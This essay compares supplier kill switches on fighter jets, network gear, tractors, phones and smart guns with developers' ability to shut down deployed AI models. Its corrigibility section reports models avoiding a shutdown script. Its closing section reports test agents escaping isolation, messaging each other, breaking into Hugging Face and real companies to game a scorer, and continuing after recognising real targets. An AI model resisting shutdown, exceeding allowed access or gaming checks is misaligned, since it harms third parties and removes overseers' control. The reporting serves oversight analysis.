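# Product kill switches and developer shutdown of deployed AI: how far the comparison holds

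## What are a product kill switch and a developer shutdown, and why compare them?

A product kill switch is any means by which a supplier, or someone who can command the supplier, can make a product stop working after the sale. Buyers of fighter jets, network equipment and consumer goods have resisted suppliers who hold such a switch, mostly because they fear political or commercial pressure. In a developer shutdown, the maker of an AI model stops the model, or a customer's access to it, after deployment. Defenders of this power usually cite safety, arguing that somebody should be able to turn off a model if it turns out to behave dangerously or if criminals find a use for it. The two powers look much alike to a buyer, so resistance to kill switches may help predict which AI systems buyers will choose.

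No one has produced evidence that the F-35, an American fighter that many allied air forces fly, contains a remote off switch. According to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, the United States would not need one, because without American parts and the network that loads mission plans and threat data onto the aircraft, a foreign fleet would soon fly badly or not at all. By contrast, Claude, a family of language models from the US company Anthropic, normally runs on computers that Anthropic or a cloud company operates, so a bank whose customer-service software sends questions to Claude holds no part of the model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice and suspend access sooner on certain grounds. If Anthropic suspended the bank's access, the bank's software would still run but would get no answers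 from Claude.

The F-35 and Claude together illustrate the three ways a supplier can disable something it has sold. The supplier can send a remote command that shuts down or locks the product, a possibility European newspapers raised about the F-35 in March 2025. It can refuse updates or parts, so that the product wears out or falls behind. It can also withdraw a service that it runs elsewhere and the product depends on, such as a data network, a satellite link or, in Claude's case, the model itself. Withdrawal can be partial. In October 2026 Ukrainian forces reported a new speed limit of about 160 kilometres per hour on their Starshield satellite terminals, which disrupted fast drones. Marinero notes in *The F-35's Software Dependencies*, a newsletter essay, that accounts differed on whether the White House, the Pentagon or Elon Musk had imposed the limit.

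Only the remote command needs a mechanism inside the product that an engineer could look for. A supplier that truthfully says it installed no switch may still be able to stop the product through refusal or withdrawal.

A supplier can use the same method of cutting off access for safety or for leverage. A safety shutdown aims to prevent harm from the system's behaviour or misuse. Leverage means cutting off a buyer, or threatening to, in order to make it concede something unrelated to safety. A supplier can act for both reasons at once, and the buyer gets the same error message either way. A selective cut-off, which removes access for some customers because of their nationality, rivalry or conduct while others keep using the same model, may indicate leverage but does not establish it. Such selection would be odd if the model itself were dangerous, but appropriate if one customer were misusing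 it.

### Four meanings of AI shutdown

People who talk about shutting down AI may mean the model's willingness to be stopped, the technical means to stop it, a contractual right to suspend it, or a government's power to order it stopped.

Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to accept correction and shutdown by those responsible for it. Nate Soares and colleagues gave the term an influential definition in 2015, which Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out as four conditions. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

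Models do not always meet even the condition about being turned off. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all since superseded) managed to carry on answering 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An explicit instruction to comply with shutdown cut the figure to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Thorstad thinks this falls well short of showing that a model would resist when catastrophe was at stake. The experiment used one task and involved no serious harm, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to let the shutdown go ahead.

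The technical means to stop a model lie outside the model. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes possible switches at many levels, from chips and data centres to software and network connections. Whoever controls a switch is its "intervention owner", who need not be the developer. For example, a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. The customer can also own a switch. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has built a product for stopping AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the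 agent needs.

A contractual right to suspend a service is worth little without the means to act on it. The event or finding that permits a shutdown under a contract or law is its trigger. Anthropic's terms contain several: a risk to its services or an attack on them, a customer's breach of the law or of the usage policy, a legal prohibition, a material increase in the cost of providing the service, and the loss of an outside vendor's product that the service requires. Most apply if Anthropic "reasonably believes or determines" that they have occurred, and the company accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. Some of these triggers can clearly serve safety, but the one about cost is commercial. Meta has a contractual right but lacks the means to act on it. It publishes models for anyone to download under a licence that prohibits military uses, and military users allegedly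 used them anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the episode as proof that legal protections offer little practical security once a model is public.

A government may be able to order a shutdown regardless of the contract. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announces a proposed US law, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers who want such switches have left it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and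 when that would be justified. Older laws can have a similar effect. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable two of its models for every customer. The definition of a kill switch therefore has to cover shutdowns ordered by anyone who can command the supplier.

A model can be fully corrigible even if its developer has no way to shut it down. Suppose a hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own servers to draft letters to patients. Training has made the model fully corrigible to the hospital, so when the head of the computing department tells it to stop, it stops mid-letter, and it never tries to prevent or delay the instruction. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes a similar ideal, an agent that responds eagerly to correction from its principal (the person it answers to) and shuts itself down without protest when asked. But the developer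 has no connection to the hospital's servers, so if it discovered a dangerous flaw, it could only ask the hospital to stop the model. Conversely, a developer that controls the computers a model runs on could cut them off even if the model ignored a user's order to stop.

The usual definitions of corrigibility do not settle whom the system should obey. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as amenability to shutdown by "authorised humans", but also notes that the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user may all have a claim on an agent's behaviour, and that ranking them is partly a governance choice. A buyer who distrusts the developer therefore has no reason to distrust corrigibility, and may want a very corrigible model as long as it obeys the buyer.

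### Where the model runs

A developer's ability to shut off a deployed model depends mostly on whose computers hold it. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and customers reach it over a network. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer who hosts can do: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that an administrative order can take a leading commercial model away from its buyers at any time, without notice and usually without any remedy under the contract.

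Other customers have the developer's model installed on systems that they control, under an agreement that keeps it from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic was in court over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company argued it has no visibility into its technology, no technical ability to control it and no kill switch once the Pentagon has deployed it. This is a litigant's description of its own product, but even if it is fully accurate, it rules out only the remote command and the withdrawal of a service. Anthropic could still decline to supply the next version. The customer would then be like an air force that cannot get parts, except that an old model keeps working as well as before.

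Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Its developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. The files can be small enough that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, takes up 12.8 gibibytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could retrain such models to bypass their refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. A host can fix a flaw for all users at once, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt the update.

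*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies the platforms that distribute a model's weights, and the companies that deploy them, as the main remaining points of control after release, because they can check who their customers are and monitor use. A buyer can keep an open-weight model indefinitely but may still depend on someone else to release a newer one. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) treats one aspect of sovereignty as the ability to build, deploy and maintain AI without an outside provider's continued cooperation, and finds that open-weight models on their own "leave important upstream dependencies unresolved".

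### The argument from analogy

The prediction about AI buyers rests on three premises:

1. Buyers avoid or punish suppliers who can disable their products.
2. Developer shutdown gives AI suppliers the same power.
3. Buyers judge the power and not its stated purpose.
4. So buyers will favour AI that its developer cannot stop.

Premise 1 is a historical claim that could be true of some markets and false of others. Premise 2 is most plausible for hosted models, only partly true of installed models, and false for open-weight copies already downloaded. That last exception makes the conclusion matter, because dissatisfied buyers can switch to open-weight models.

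The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Without it, a developer could reply that its switch exists for safety, and the history of jets and network equipment would be irrelevant. The premise rests on the idea of credible commitment, a promise that the other side believes because breaking it would be impossible, harmful to whoever made it, or quickly exposed. A supplier's good intentions don't make its promise credible, because intentions and governments change. Woodward and Rogoyski give satellite navigation as an example. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on alternatives to the American GPS because the United States could deny the signal in a crisis. They argue that the possibility was enough, even among friends, because assurances are "never fully credible".

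Some writers already accept the conclusion, at least for governments. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a state needs open-weight models "that cannot be withdrawn by vendor policy". Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, considers the European fear overblown, because Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies than ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving them. He still thinks Chinese open-weight models may prove irresistible to Europeans, partly because they offer independence and partly because they are much cheaper to run. The cost difference makes the argument harder to test, since a company may choose an open-weight model to save money rather than to avoid a kill switch.

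If the conclusion is true, demand works against a safeguard. Customers could still stop their own copies, as the hospital can, but nobody else could. That matters when the operator is careless or malicious, or when every copy has the same flaw and somebody needs to stop them all. Such models are no longer weak. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American government assessment, from July 2026, of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Breaking into the simulated corporate network used in the test takes 32 steps, or about twenty hours' work for a human expert. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models, tested with their system-level safeguards off, reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack.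 If such abilities become too dangerous, the American developers can withdraw their hosted models, but Moonshot cannot withdraw the copies of Kimi K3 that people have downloaded.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* opposes open release of the most capable systems, but grants that open weights allow private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few companies. Tighter developer control over shutdown would not necessarily help, either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that severely limiting access without offering a governed alternative is likely to send demand to providers outside Western regulation. A developer could then keep a working safety switch but lose the riskiest users to models it does not control.

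## What did buyers of earlier products object to?

The argument's first premise is that buyers avoid or punish suppliers who can disable what they sell. Testing it requires evidence of what buyers did as well as what they feared, because a government may object to a supplier for years and still buy its jets. The F-35 has the fullest record of buyers' fears and actions.

### The F-35

In early March 2025 the Trump administration stopped military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. It resumed both about a week later, but allied governments had seen how fast Washington could withdraw support from a country at war. An old rumour that American officials could remotely disable exported F-35s then resurfaced. TWZ reports that news outlets in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom ran stories touching on it within about a week.

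Officials denied almost at once that the F-35 could be disabled remotely. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, told a newspaper on 5 March that he had no indication that this was possible and that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft". The Swiss defence ministry said the jet could not be blocked by interfering with its electronics, and that Switzerland needed nobody's consent to use its weapons in its defence. Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, referred reporters to the Belgian and Swiss statements. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said, "There is no kill switch", as Dazio and Copp reported in *Trump’s trade war could claim a new victim* (2025).

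Buyers' dependence on American support mattered more than a remote command, which was easier to deny. The Pentagon office also promised all users "the full functionality and support they require", and so conceded that they require support. Winslow Wheeler, who spent three decades working on defence for members of Congress, told Dazio and Copp, "You're not just buying an airplane, you're buying a relationship with the United States." He said the jet needs constant American upgrades to operate in combat, so delayed updates alone could make a fleet unusable.

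Parts and maintenance are one half of that relationship. Lockheed Martin and, to a lesser extent, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney kept the rights to key technical data, so they can limit what maintenance others may do. Many of the boxes that hold critical electronics arrive sealed for export-control reasons, and the customer must send them back to designated facilities because nobody in its own country knows how to repair them. TWZ adds that spare parts run short even in peacetime and even for American squadrons, so a fleet cut off from the supply chain would have few spares. Its mechanics could strip some jets for parts to keep others flying, but only for a while.

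The F-35 also depends on mission data. Before a sortie, ground crews load a package that describes enemy air defences and plots the route on which the aircraft is hardest to detect. Without it, a pilot is easier to find and shoot down. The package travels over ALIS, a network that also manages the supply of parts and is gradually being replaced by ODIN. The data files depend on work at facilities in the United States. Eleven countries, including Britain, Japan and Israel, pay the whole cost of the unit that programs and tests their mission data, yet American policy bars them from running independent tests outside the continental United States. Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory and renewed the request in 2006. According to the analyst Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, Washington finally refused in 2009, judging that its partners were already committed and would assume American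 good faith.

Israel is the only F-35 operator that has negotiated the right to fly its jets outside the ALIS logistics network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, although it still needs parts from abroad. Buyers' dependence on the supplier is therefore partly a matter of contract, and a buyer with enough bargaining power and foresight could reduce it before signing.

Turkey shows that Washington was prepared to cut off a partner. In 2019 the United States, with the support of other partners, expelled Turkey from the programme because it had bought Russian S-400 air-defence missiles. Turkey never received jets it had already paid for, and its companies lost their place in the supply chain. The motive was mixed. American officials said that the Russian system could gather intelligence on the F-35, which is a reason to protect the aircraft, but the expulsion also punished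 an ally for an arms purchase and gave it an incentive to reverse course. The ban has since become a bargaining matter like any other: in July 2026 Trump suggested that he might lift it, according to McIntyre (2026), in *Can Turkey finally be trusted with America’s premier fighter jet?*

The buyers mainly feared political coercion. Nuno Melo, then Portugal's defence minister, publicly worried that the United States might impose limits on use, maintenance and components. Richard Aboulafia, an aerospace consultant, told NPR's Scott Neuman in March 2025 that even if the switch was a myth, the rumours probably showed a lack of trust, and that Europeans might fear losing parts and updates in a war with Russia. Buyers were less concerned about attacks by outsiders, though that concern was older. TWZ had warned before 2025 that attackers could use ALIS to feed false information to the jets or disrupt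 their operation, and several countries had worked on firewalls to protect their own data within the network.

### What the F-35's buyers did next

Canada, which agreed in 2023 to buy 88 F-35s, went furthest among the countries with a signed contract. Prime Minister Mark Carney put the order under review soon after taking office in March 2025, amid Trump's threats of tariffs and annexation. The review should have ended that September, but it was still open in late October 2026, when The Canadian Press' *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S* (2026) announced the arrival of the first two aircraft. Ottawa has committed money to at least 16 jets and has ordered spare parts. Earlier that October, the defence minister, David McGuinty, announced $4 billion for the transition to the F-35 (Cosh, *David McGuinty Announces $4 Billion For F-35 Transition Project*, 2026). The other 72 jets remain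 in doubt. On 29 October The Canadian Press reported that Saab, the Swedish maker of the rival Gripen, was preparing to build its jets in Canada if Carney chooses a mixed fleet.

Fear of a cut-off is only one of Canada's possible motives. Trump had mused about selling allies jets with limited capabilities, which would trouble a buyer even if Washington never withheld parts. McGuinty has also cited industrial benefits and new uncrewed aircraft as factors in the decision. The order also gives Canada leverage. Trinh (2026), in *F-35 review part of ‘extremely complex’ negotiation as trade talks continues*, quotes McGuinty acknowledging that a purchase of that size would normally be a "point of debate or dialog" between sovereign nations. The US ambassador has said that backing out could jeopardize Norad, the two countries' joint air-defence command. A long review makes sense as bargaining whether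 or not anyone in Ottawa believes that Washington would ground Canadian jets.

Switzerland has cut its F-35 order, but for financial reasons. It agreed to buy 36 jets and now expects about 30, because inflation and contract complications pushed the programme past its ceiling of 6.035 billion francs. Keeping all 36 would cost another 1.1 billion. *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter* (Larson, 2026) notes that a parliamentary committee found the supposedly fixed price had never existed. The lower house of parliament nevertheless declined to stop the purchase in September 2026, according to *Nationalrat will F-35-Beschaffung trotz Problemen nicht stoppen* (Kleinschmidt, 2026).

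Denmark had perhaps the strongest reason of any buyer to fear American pressure, since Trump was demanding Greenland. In March 2025 Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35. That October the Danish government decided to buy 16 more. The Netherlands and Norway had voiced support for the jet even during the alarm. Germany has 35 on order and has lost its main long-term alternative, a fighter it was developing with France and Spain. *After FCAS demise, Germany's options include ordering more F-35 warplanes* (Sprenger, 2026) lists a larger F-35 order among the country's choices.

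Countries that had not yet ordered were freer to look elsewhere. Spain dropped the F-35 from consideration in August 2025 and said it would rely on European aircraft. Portugal is choosing among four candidates to replace its ageing F-16s, according to Cabrita-Mendes (2026) in *Caças suecos aceleram na corrida para substituir F-16*. Dassault, the French maker of the Rafale, made a formal offer in July 2026, and the tender will come after Portugal adopts its next military spending law, according to Großwald's *Dassault Confirms a Formal Rafale Offer to Portugal Submitted in July* (2026). The United States is still promoting the F-35 there, as Newdick reported in *U.S. Makes F-35 Push As Portugal Weighs F-16 Replacement* (2026).

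Even angry customers tend to stay with the F-35 programme. Two partner countries had threatened to leave by 2019, but neither did (Insinna, *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t*, 2019). The most likely reason is the lack of a substitute, since the Gripen, Rafale and Eurofighter do not have the F-35's stealth. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35. He also pointed out that a country relying on American satellites, intelligence and munitions gains little by changing only its aircraft.

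Premise 1 therefore needs to be conditional on buyers having a good enough alternative. Fear of a cut-off made governments review contracts, court rival manufacturers and delay, and it helped the rivals most when a buyer was uncommitted. Committed buyers kept products they could not replace. An AI developer whose customers had the same fear would lose few sales if no other model were good enough, and many if one were.

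### Network equipment and tractors

Governments that excluded Huawei from their mobile networks feared above all that the Chinese state could order the company to spy on those networks or disrupt them. Australia's 2018 guidance on 5G networks described the risk as suppliers subject to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". Governments did not need proof that Huawei had ever received such an order to exclude it. British officials also worried about careless software engineering. The board overseeing Britain's inspection of Huawei equipment reported in 2019 that it had left flaws which any capable attacker might exploit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these flaws.

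Farmers worried more about repairs than about foreign governments. A modern John Deere tractor can stop or slow down when its software detects a fault, and for some repairs only authorised dealers have had the full software tool needed to fix it. Farmers feared losing days of a short harvest while they waited for a technician, and having to pay whatever the dealer asked. Many also resented not fully controlling a machine they had paid for. Deere gave them grounds for this in 2015, when it told the US Copyright Office that buyers of its vehicles received only an implied licence to use the software inside.

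### Five kinds of objection

The complaints about jets, networks and tractors fall into five kinds. The first is political coercion, which was the main objection in the F-35 case and a major one in Huawei's. Buyers fear that a government will use the supplier to extract a concession from them or to weaken them in a conflict. Because this objection is about motive, a safety purpose could answer it, provided buyers believed that safety was the real purpose. If Portugal were sure that Washington would withhold F-35 support only to deal with a dangerous fault, much as regulators ground an airliner, it would have no reason to fear blackmail.

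Farmers objected to commercial pressure, fearing they would have to pay the dealer. This objection also concerns the supplier's motive, so a genuine safety purpose could answer it in principle. But buyers know that the supplier profits whenever a customer has to come back for a repair, an upgrade or a replacement.

Vulnerability to attackers is different, because an attacker who captures a shutdown command can use it whatever the supplier's reason for installing it, just as an attacker could exploit one of Huawei's flaws even though it was accidental. A safety purpose does not make a switch harder to hijack, but it can make the risk worth taking, for example if the switch prevents more harm than its hijacking would be likely to cause.

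Mistaken activation covers shutdowns by accident, on bad evidence, or at a moment when stopping the product does more harm than the fault would. A good motive may even make such mistakes more likely, because a supplier that wants to prevent an accident has reason to act on early and doubtful signs, and so will sometimes disable products that were fine. Better tests, a warning and a way to restore service help the buyer whatever the supplier intends.

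Owners lose control over their property even if nobody ever uses the switch. Some farmers would object to a lock even if a perfectly benevolent dealer held it. Safety is the strongest reply to this objection when the product endangers other people, since few societies let owners impose any risk they like on their neighbours. When only the owner is at risk, the lock looks more like paternalism.

The claim that buyers resisted mainly because of the supplier's leverage fits the F-35 and tractors well, but it fits Huawei only in part, because spying and poor security were also major concerns. Defending a switch as a safety measure is difficult because the safety argument is most relevant to objections about coercion and commercial pressure, and on those the buyer has to take the supplier's word.

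### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung carried out one of the largest remote shutdowns of a consumer product because its Galaxy Note 7 phone was a fire risk. It launched the phone in August 2016, and within two weeks owners were reporting batteries that overheated and caught fire. On 2 September Samsung stopped sales and offered to exchange about 2.5 million phones worldwide. Some of the replacements caught fire too. One filled the cabin of an airliner with smoke before take-off in Louisville, Kentucky, and the crew evacuated the passengers.

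Samsung ended production of the Note 7 on 11 October. Two days later, the company and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission expanded their voluntary recall to about 1.9 million phones in the United States. By then Samsung had received 96 American reports of overheating batteries, including 13 of burns and 47 of property damage. Owners could choose a refund or another phone. The Department of Transportation also banned the Note 7 from aircraft.

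Many owners kept the Galaxy Note 7 despite the recall. Samsung first sent them warnings, then an update that stopped the battery charging beyond 60 per cent. On 9 December, when more than 93 per cent of the American phones had been returned, the company announced a final update that would stop the rest from charging, starting on 19 December. They would then work only while plugged in, if at all. Mobile networks in Australia and New Zealand blocked the phones from connecting, and Samsung's European update at first capped the charge at 30 per cent.

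American mobile operators distributed the update to their own customers, so Samsung needed their help. Verizon refused on the day of the announcement. It said some customers had no other phone to switch to, and it would not cut them off during the holiday travel season, when they might need to reach family, doctors or the emergency services. This was an objection of the mistaken-activation kind, because Verizon thought a shutdown in December could endanger the people it was meant to protect. Verizon did not dispute the fires or accuse Samsung of pressuring anyone. T-Mobile released the update on 27 December, and Verizon did so on 5 January 2017, after the holidays.

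The shutdown provoked little other organised resistance and does not seem to have driven buyers away. Samsung reported record American pre-orders for its next flagship phone, the Galaxy S8, in April 2017. This is modest evidence on its own, since customers forgave the fires as well as the shutdown, and a good phone may have outweighed both. Most Note 7 owners had also given up their phones voluntarily, so the update forced only a small remainder, who had ignored months of warnings, to stop using theirs. Still, if premise 1 were true in its plain form, we would expect some buyers to punish a company that had just shown it could make a customer's phone useless.

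### Locks that owners wanted and guns they refused

A second shutdown feature, which lets owners disable stolen phones, became normal in the same decade. Police and prosecutors in American cities wanted it so that thieves would have nothing worth selling. In 2013 CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, objected that hackers could use such a switch to disable the phones of whole groups, such as police or defence staff, and that an owner might be unable to revive a phone after recovering it. California required the feature in a 2014 law that took effect in July 2015. The law addressed some of those objections by letting the owner trigger the lock, reverse it and opt out of having it. Millions of people now use such locks without much thought.

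"Smart guns" had a good safety case but got a much worse reception. A smart gun fires only for an authorised user, whom it recognises by a fingerprint or by a radio signal from a ring or watch. Its advocates wanted to prevent children from shooting themselves or others, and thieves from using stolen weapons. The gun needs no remote connection to a supplier, so it is only loosely related to a kill switch. But like a kill switch, it can stop the owner from using the product, and its makers defend it on safety grounds.

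New Jersey's Childproof Handgun Law of 2002 gave gun owners a reason to fear smart handguns before any were on sale. Once one went on sale anywhere in the United States, the state would begin a process that would bar its dealers from selling most other handguns within about three years. The law exempted police weapons, and gun owners asked why officers should not trust their lives to the technology if it was reliable enough for everyone else.

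The law probably delayed the guns it was meant to promote. In 2014 Andy Raymond, a dealer in Rockville, Maryland, planned to sell the Armatix iP1, a pistol that fired only near a matching watch. Opponents saw that a single sale in Maryland might trigger the restriction in New Jersey. Raymond received death threats and withdrew the pistol almost immediately. New Jersey's attorney general later concluded that the iP1 did not meet the law's definition, because another person could fire it if the watch was close by. In 2019 the state replaced the ban on other handguns with a requirement that dealers stock at least one approved smart gun once any became available.

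Much of the opposition to smart guns was to making them compulsory. The National Rifle Association, the main American gun owners' lobby, said that it did not oppose smart guns for people who wanted them, but opposed any law requiring them. *The US Public's Preference for Safer Guns*, a national survey published by Wolfson and colleagues in 2016, found that 59 per cent of respondents said they would be willing to choose a childproof gun if they were buying a new handgun. Saying so in a survey is much easier than buying one, but the answers do not suggest a strong, widespread aversion to the idea.

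Reliability was also a concern, because a gun could fail to recognise its owner during a burglary. That would be a mistaken activation, and it could happen however well-intentioned the manufacturer was. The fear of outsiders also had some basis. In 2017 a hacker known as Plore showed that about $15 worth of magnets could make the iP1 fire without its watch, and that a radio transmitter could stop it from firing at all. Some owners also feared that the electronics would let a government disable privately held guns, which would be another case of political coercion, though there was no evidence that the iP1 had such a function.

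### When safety is a cover for profit

Buyers have some reason to be suspicious when a supplier cites safety. In May 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission published *Nixing the Fix*, a report to Congress on how manufacturers stop customers and independent shops from repairing products. Manufacturers glued in batteries, withheld manuals and parts, and used software locks. They had defended these practices partly on safety grounds, arguing for instance that an untrained person might puncture a lithium battery and start a fire.

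The commission found "scant evidence" for the manufacturers' justifications. It accepted that a damaged battery can be dangerous, but manufacturers had not supported their claims that authorised technicians were more careful or that independent ones failed to take proper precautions. The commission also thought that giving people better information and parts might reduce some of the danger, but the restrictions prevented this.

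The commission established that manufacturers used safety to defend restrictions that brought them repair business, and could not support that defence when a regulator asked. It did not establish what each company privately believed, and an engineer at a phone company may honestly fear what customers will do to a battery. For a farmer or phone owner, the effect is much the same as if safety were a pretext. In January 2025 the commission also sued Deere, alleging that its restrictions on tractor repair had raised farmers' costs.

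### What separated acceptance from refusal

Samsung, advocates of smart guns and manufacturers who restricted repairs all cited safety, with very different results, so a safety purpose did not by itself determine how buyers reacted. The extent of the manufacturer's power over the product doesn't alone explain their reactions either. Samsung's update disabled phones completely, while repair restrictions don't affect a product until it breaks, yet the repair restrictions led to the longer fight.

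Outside evidence seems to have made a large difference to how buyers reacted. Note 7 owners did not have to take Samsung's word that the phone was dangerous, because they had seen pictures of burned phones, and a government agency had published the number of overheating reports and announced the recall jointly with Samsung. Nobody outside the US government could check in the same way why it might slow the supply of F-35 parts. An outside agency did check the safety case for repair restrictions and found it weak.

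Buyers' objections also depended on who gained. Samsung estimated that the Note 7 cost it more than $5 billion in operating profit, and the final update won it no concession from anyone. By contrast, a manufacturer that forbids outside repairs earns the repair fees, and a government that withholds jet parts may win a change of policy.

Objections also depended on how owners were treated. Samsung's customers could get a refund or a different phone, and the recall covered every Note 7. The owner of a stolen phone chose to lock it. New Jersey's gun buyers would have lost the option of buying a conventional gun, and an air force cut off from the F-35 could not buy a stealth fighter from another Western manufacturer. Verizon's refusal fits this pattern, since it objected on behalf of customers who had no other phone to switch to.

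These cases differ in too many other ways to show which condition mattered most. A phone costs several hundred dollars and can be replaced in an afternoon, while a fighter fleet costs billions and may decide whether a country can defend itself. Gun owners had political loyalties that phone owners did not. Still, the cases count against the strong form of premise 3, that buyers judge only the power and ignore its purpose. Buyers considered the purpose when someone other than the supplier could confirm it, and they were more forgiving when the supplier paid for the shutdown and left them with something else to use.

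## Does it matter that the danger can come from the AI itself?

An AI agent might pursue goals that its owner never set, which a fighter jet does not do. If so, somebody may need to stop an AI system for a reason that doesn't apply to a jet, and buyers might accept a developer's shutdown power more readily than a kill switch. The Galaxy Note 7, a phone that could catch fire, was also dangerous without anyone intending it, so suppliers might have to disable other products for safety too. But a burning phone harms whoever is near it and does not try to escape containment. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests, though nobody had told them to attack those organisations.

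### What happened in the tests

In early July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that its customers' models have, and relied on isolating the agents from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and some tasks may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet.

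*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The agents already knew how to generate the hidden codes, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

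OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents from that search, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed within about an hour. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

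An unreleased Anthropic model stopped its attack when it concluded the target was real. This may have been luck, because the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same record. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access for a test.

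Whether these agents pursued goals that nobody had set depends on what counts as a goal. OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed", and some of its agents drifted from their assigned tasks to collecting passwords and access for the group. In the longer assessment it published in September, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. It blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Both companies had told their agents to break into something, and the agents broke into the wrong targets. So there is better evidence that agents will use forbidden means to reach an assigned goal than that they have goals of their own. The distinction matters for predicting what later models will do, but Hugging Face had to remove the intruders in either case.

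### Who could have stopped the agents

OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, because they ran on its own computers, but it missed several chances. In late May an internal team saw an agent passing messages and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff on call investigated and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed some of its weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July.

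The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged, stopped it on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. OpenAI stopped the test only after another alarm on 19 July, and did not find and shut down the last version from the model family mainly responsible until 29 July. OpenAI's off switch worked, but it didn't help until someone with the authority to use it understood what the agents were doing.

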